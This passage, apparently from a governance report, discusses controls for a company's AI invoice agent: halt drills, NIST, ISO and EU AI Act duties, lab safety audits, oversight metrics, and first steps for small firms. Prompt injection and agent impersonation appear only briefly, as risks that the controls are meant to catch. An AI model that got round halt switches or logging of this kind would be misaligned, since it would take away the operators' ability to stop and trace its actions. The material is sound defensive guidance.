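A failed drill leads to improvement only if the result reaches someone who can fund a repair or take the agent out of use. For that to happen, the company has to link each requirement to a control that meets it, a test of that control, the test result, an owner, and a decision to fix the problem, accept it or stop the activity.

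### From a requirement to a decision

One of the manufacturer's requirements is that the analyst on duty can halt the invoice agent within a minute. The table shows an imagined set of drills that test this requirement after the company has started letting small payments go out automatically.

| Step | Invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Requirement | The analyst on duty can halt the agent's payments within a minute of deciding to |
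| Control | A switch in the payment system that refuses all the agent's requests |
| Test | Ten unannounced drills on a copy of the system, half of them at weekends |
| Result | Eight halts took less than a minute; two at weekends took 14 minutes because a new analyst's account could not use the switch |
| Owner | Security chief for the switch, finance director for the remaining payment risk |
| Decision | Fix the account within two days, repeat the weekend drills, and send no automatic payments at weekends until they pass |

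The decision depends on how much harm the delay could cause. An agent limited to four actions a minute could take 56 actions in 14 minutes, and its automatic payments could reach the $40,000 daily limit. That risk justifies a temporary stop. If an employee still released every payment, the extra drafts would mostly waste time, and the finance director could reasonably accept the delay for two days.

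A decision to fix a problem needs a due date and a repeat of the test, a decision to accept a risk needs an expiry date, and a decision to stop needs a condition for restarting. Without a due date and a retest, a fix can be reported as in progress every month for a year.

Companies often complete the first two steps and name an owner but have no test. IAPP, a professional association for privacy, observes that teams point to an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. It says the real evidence is the named reviewer, their authority to decide, the event that triggers an intervention, the escalation route and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. An internal auditor can check for this gap by picking a requirement and asking for its latest test result, then picking an old failure and asking what changed afterwards.

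### How the frameworks fit together

Published frameworks help a company notice requirements it has missed. They overlap a good deal, and the halt requirement fits all the main ones.

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0 (February 2024) lists outcomes under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. One outcome is that the organisation contains incidents. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) (January 2023) covers a wider range of harms, including unfair or unreliable results. It calls for a way to deactivate a system that departs from its intended use, and for people who know they are responsible for doing so.

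NIST's AI RMF refers readers to NIST's CSF for cybersecurity risks, according to *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). This profile, also known as NIST IR 8596, shows which CSF outcomes matter most for AI. Its three parts cover securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. The first matters most for the invoice agent.

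The most detailed layer is SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. An overlay adapts a selection of these controls to one kind of system. An overlay for agents might specify who can disable an agent's account and how often to test this.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, requires the organisation using the agent to have a management system for AI. This means that the company sets objectives, assigns roles, assesses risks, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. For the halt requirement, an auditor would look for evidence that the company planned the drills, reviewed the two failures and acted on them.

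| Framework | Status in early December 2026 | Can a company get a certificate? |
|---|---|---|
| CSF 2.0 | Final | NIST offers none |
| AI RMF | Version 1.0 published | NIST offers none |
| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | Preliminary draft; NIST is reviewing comments | No |
| SP 800-53 overlays (COSIS) | Concept paper and one outline | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Final | Yes, from an independent certification body |

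The two unfinished NIST projects have moved slowly. Comments on the profile closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST planned to release the next draft that year. In November, NIST's project page, now called *Cyber SI Profile*, still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments". *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists the profile's stability over time and the need for consistent terms among the themes of a January discussion.

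According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the overlay project took that name on 20 October and plans five overlays, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. The only outline so far, from NIST (2026), is for predictive AI, such as a model that forecasts demand. The manufacturer therefore has no official overlay for its invoice agent and must choose controls from the full catalogue itself.

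An ISO certificate covers a management system within a stated scope and does not certify that a particular agent is secure. A supplier might be certified for its recruitment software and also sell an invoice agent that the auditors never examined. Buyers should read the scope and ask for the statement of applicability, the document in which a certified company lists the controls it uses and justifies those it leaves out.

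The manufacturer could begin with the CSF, apply the AI RMF when deciding whether a use of AI is acceptable, and seek an ISO certificate only if customers want one. It should keep one list of tests and note which frameworks each test supports, so that staff do not repeat the same drill for each auditor.

### The EU AI Act's duties and dates

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but the duties that matter most for security, which concern "high-risk" systems, do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act in July and postponed them.

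| Type of system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Products, or safety components of products, under the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems for public authorities that were in use before those dates | 2 August 2030 |

Other high-risk systems in use before the relevant date fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards are ready, so companies should not count on another extension.

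The European Commission's *Article 12* requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The records must help people identify risks and monitor the system. For most systems, the article does not list which fields to record, so a company could comply and still have no record of the text that misled its agent.

Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk systems must resist outsiders' attempts to change their use, output or performance. The article lists poisoned training data, poisoned models and inputs that cause a model to make mistakes. It does not mention prompt injection, though the general duty appears to cover it. The measures must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", which leaves much to judgement. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal analysis, identifies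 shortcomings in the article and is meant to help those writing the missing standards and measurement methods.

The EU AI Act divides the oversight duty between a system's provider, roughly its developer, and the organisation using it. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to enable people to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it "in a safe state". The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. The organisation must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk covered by the act, it must suspend use and notify the authorities. IAPP finds that many medium-sized companies have a retention policy but no proof that it covers their AI systems.

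The invoice agent is probably not high-risk. Bundesnetzagentur's *High-risk AI systems*, guidance from a German regulator, explains that Annex III covers specified purposes in eight areas, and paying suppliers is not among them. The classification could change if the company used the agent to judge its employees' performance or the creditworthiness of self-employed suppliers. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, leaving the final decision to an employee would not by itself avoid a high-risk classification. The Legal 500 reports that the Commission had not adopted the final version by 20 November. The manufacturer should record why it considers the agent not high-risk under the act and review that reasoning whenever the agent's purpose changes.

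Some duties apply regardless of that classification. Companies must take steps to help their staff understand AI, and since 2 August 2026 the act has required that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. The second duty matters if the invoice agent starts answering suppliers' emails.

Rules for particular industries may be stricter. For example, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks and other financial firms since January 2025. It requires them to manage technology risks, report major incidents, test their systems and keep a register of contracts with technology suppliers. A bank that used the invoice agent would already have to meet these requirements, whatever rules the AI Act sets for the agent. The AI Act avoids some duplication by letting a financial institution meet its monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial law.

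### Outside auditors at the largest AI companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December to monitor model safety, according to a White House statement of 3 December quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also announce a process for introducing controls that check, among other things, whether models access technical systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and an independent committee of each company's board will aim to review compliance by the same date.

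These dates add detail to an accord the companies signed in September. The accord carries no penalties, puts no agency in charge and does not specify what an auditor must test, according to the National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the auditors have no set deadline for finishing.

In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated security agreements with companies for the US government applies the legal test for such agreements to the accord. The test requires them to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The former official objects that the accord says only "we believe each company should" adopt the controls. The December dates answer part of this criticism, because anyone can check whether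 a company has announced an auditor. But they do not make the audit effective, and an auditor who finds a serious fault may have no power to make the company correct it. AI systems are also changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, according to Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

The audits could still help the manufacturer if its model comes from one of these companies. The manufacturer could ask who carried out the audit, which model version they tested, what they were not allowed to see and which findings remain open. Even a thorough audit of the model would not cover the manufacturer's own connectors, permissions or payment approvals.

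### A small set of measures

Managers need a few figures that could change a decision. The manufacturer could track the share of agents with an owner, the time it takes to revoke access, the share of actions traceable to a principal (the party whose authority was used) and the results of drills.

Suppose the company knows of 400 agents. The registry contains 340 of them, and the listed owners of 306 have confirmed that they are responsible.

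registered: 340 ÷ 400 = 85%

confirmed owner: 306 ÷ 400 = 76.5%

A team that wants a better figure can divide 306 by 340 and report 90%, which leaves out the 60 unregistered agents. The correct figures can mislead too, because they cover only known agents. If a search finds another 100 unregistered agents, the two shares fall to 68% and 61.2%, even though the company now knows about more of its agents. This gives a manager with a target of 85% a reason not to search, so the company should also report the number of newly found agents and treat a thorough search as good work.

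An average across all agents also gives a lunch-menu chatbot the same weight as the invoice agent. If only eight of the 20 agents that can move money have a confirmed owner, the figure that needs attention is 40%. Confirmation can also mean little, because one executive might accept 150 agents by clicking a link in an email. An auditor should therefore phone a few owners and ask what their agents can do.

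The company should measure revocation time from the decision to revoke an agent's access to the last request that any system accepts from that agent. If the identity team stops measuring when it closes the account, it will miss tokens that still work. The company should also report the slowest result, because averages hide the worst cases. If nine revocations take a minute each and a tenth takes six hours, the median is one minute and the mean is about 37 minutes, but an attacker may have the credential that takes six hours. The agents to be tested should be chosen at random, since staff will otherwise tend to pick the easy ones.

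To measure traceability, auditors should start with the payment system's list of drafts. If they can trace 197 of 200 drafts to the person or agent whose authority was used, traceability is 98.5%. If they start with the agent's own log, they may get 100%, because actions missing from the log are not counted. They can also get 100% if an agent impersonates Ana, even though every payment is traced to the wrong principal. Small samples can also miss untraceable drafts. If 6% of drafts were untraceable, a random sample of 50 would contain none of them about 5% of the time.

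Announcing a drill or repeating a familiar scenario makes the drill easier to pass, so a team that has passed every drill for two years may be excellent, or its drills may be too easy. Managers learn more from a record of what failed and whether each repair passed a second test than from the pass rate.

The company should decide in advance what action each figure will trigger. For example, an agent that can move money could lose its payment access after seven days without a confirmed owner. It also helps not to base bonuses on these figures, because the people who would receive the bonuses produce most of the figures themselves.

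### Whether such programmes reduce harm

There is better evidence for individual controls than for whole programmes. In laboratory tests, researchers ran the same agents with and without a defence and counted successful attacks. The Salesloft Drift thefts were close to a natural experiment, because Okta's IP address restriction kept out attackers who got into other customers' accounts.

No published study seems to compare harm in otherwise similar organisations with and without a full security operating model for AI. Vendor surveys are not a substitute, because they show only what practitioners believe, which practices they report and sometimes which problems they have noticed. Organisations with better monitoring notice more problems. If two companies each have ten incidents, and one detects eight while the other detects two, a survey will make the better-monitored company appear to have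 four times as many incidents.

Breach-cost studies have a different weakness, because they start with organisations that suffered a breach. IBM's 2025 study found that 97% of organisations reporting a breach of an AI model or application lacked proper access controls for AI. This figure shows a link between missing controls and breaches only if the share was lower among organisations without a breach. Even then, organisations with the controls may differ in other ways, such as having more money and more experienced staff.

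A closer comparison is ordinary IT security, where the UK government reports that organisations with the basic controls in its Cyber Essentials scheme make 92% fewer insurance claims. Careful organisations are more likely to join such a scheme, so the controls probably don't explain the whole difference. The scheme also covers matters such as software updates and access control, not agents. The figure is still a reason to expect that the ordinary security controls in an operating model for AI are worth having.

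Audits can show that a control existed and worked when someone tested it, but they rarely show what would have happened without it. Companies also usually choose and pay their own auditors.

A single company would struggle to produce better evidence about serious incidents. Suppose it has 20 business units, each with a 10% chance of a serious agent incident in a year, and introduces new controls in ten of them. If the controls halve the risk, it should expect an average of half an incident a year in those ten units and one in the others, so it would learn almost nothing about the controls from a year's results. It could learn more by planting harmless attacks in both groups and counting how many succeed. Insurers or regulators could study real losses across thousands of companies if those companies described their controls and incidents in the same way.

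### The objection that compliance displaces security

Many security practitioners complain that compliance takes time from the work it is meant to support. An engineer collecting screenshots for an auditor, for example, has less time to remove the invoice agent's unnecessary permissions. Requirements also change more slowly than attacks, and a certificate may persuade executives that the problem is solved. The European Union acknowledged part of this complaint when it postponed the high-risk duties, saying that delays in standards and national arrangements had made compliance more of a burden than expected.

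Without outside requirements, much of the security work might not happen. Delinea's survey suggested that security requirements often give way to business speed. A law, or a customer who insists on a certificate, gives the security chief an argument that is hard to dismiss for the sake of a sales deadline. Outside requirements also make companies keep records that investigators later need.

Neither side has measured which effect is larger. The objection is strongest when the evidence is policies and signed statements, and much weaker when it is test results. A log of the payment system refusing a forbidden request satisfies an auditor and also shows engineers that the control works. A company can compare the hours its staff spend preparing evidence with the hours they spend fixing problems the tests found. If they spend 40 hours a month on evidence and three on fixes, the company should ask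 its auditors to accept fewer documents and more test results.

### What a small organisation should do first

A company with 30 employees has no security operations centre and perhaps one person who looks after its computers, so it cannot run the full arrangement. Most of its agents will be features of products it already buys. The steps below are in a sensible order for such a company, but the order is a judgement and nobody has tested it against alternatives.

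1. List the agents that can reach company email, files or money, starting with the sign-in grants in the main office software. Remove any that nobody recognises or uses.
2. Write one employee's name beside each remaining agent.
3. Keep a person in charge of releasing payments, and phone suppliers on a known number before changing their bank details.
4. Take away access the agents do not need, replace old API keys, and limit where credentials work if the product allows it.
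5. Turn on the product's logs and find out how long the supplier keeps them.
6. Write half a page on how to disconnect each important agent and whom to call, then try it.

The third step comes early because it limits the loss even if the others fail. It takes a few minutes for each new bank account and works against forged emails as well as hidden instructions. The sixth step often reveals that only one employee knows the administrator's password, which is better discovered before an emergency.

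A small company is usually better off buying a finished product than building an agent, because the supplier then takes responsibility for the model, the platform and much of the application. It can leave certification until a customer asks for it. It can also take only what it needs from the large frameworks; NIST says organisations may borrow as many or as few suggestions from its overlays as they find useful. If the company develops a high-risk system, the amended EU law allows it simpler technical documentation and a quality management system proportionate to its size, but the system must still meet the security requirements.
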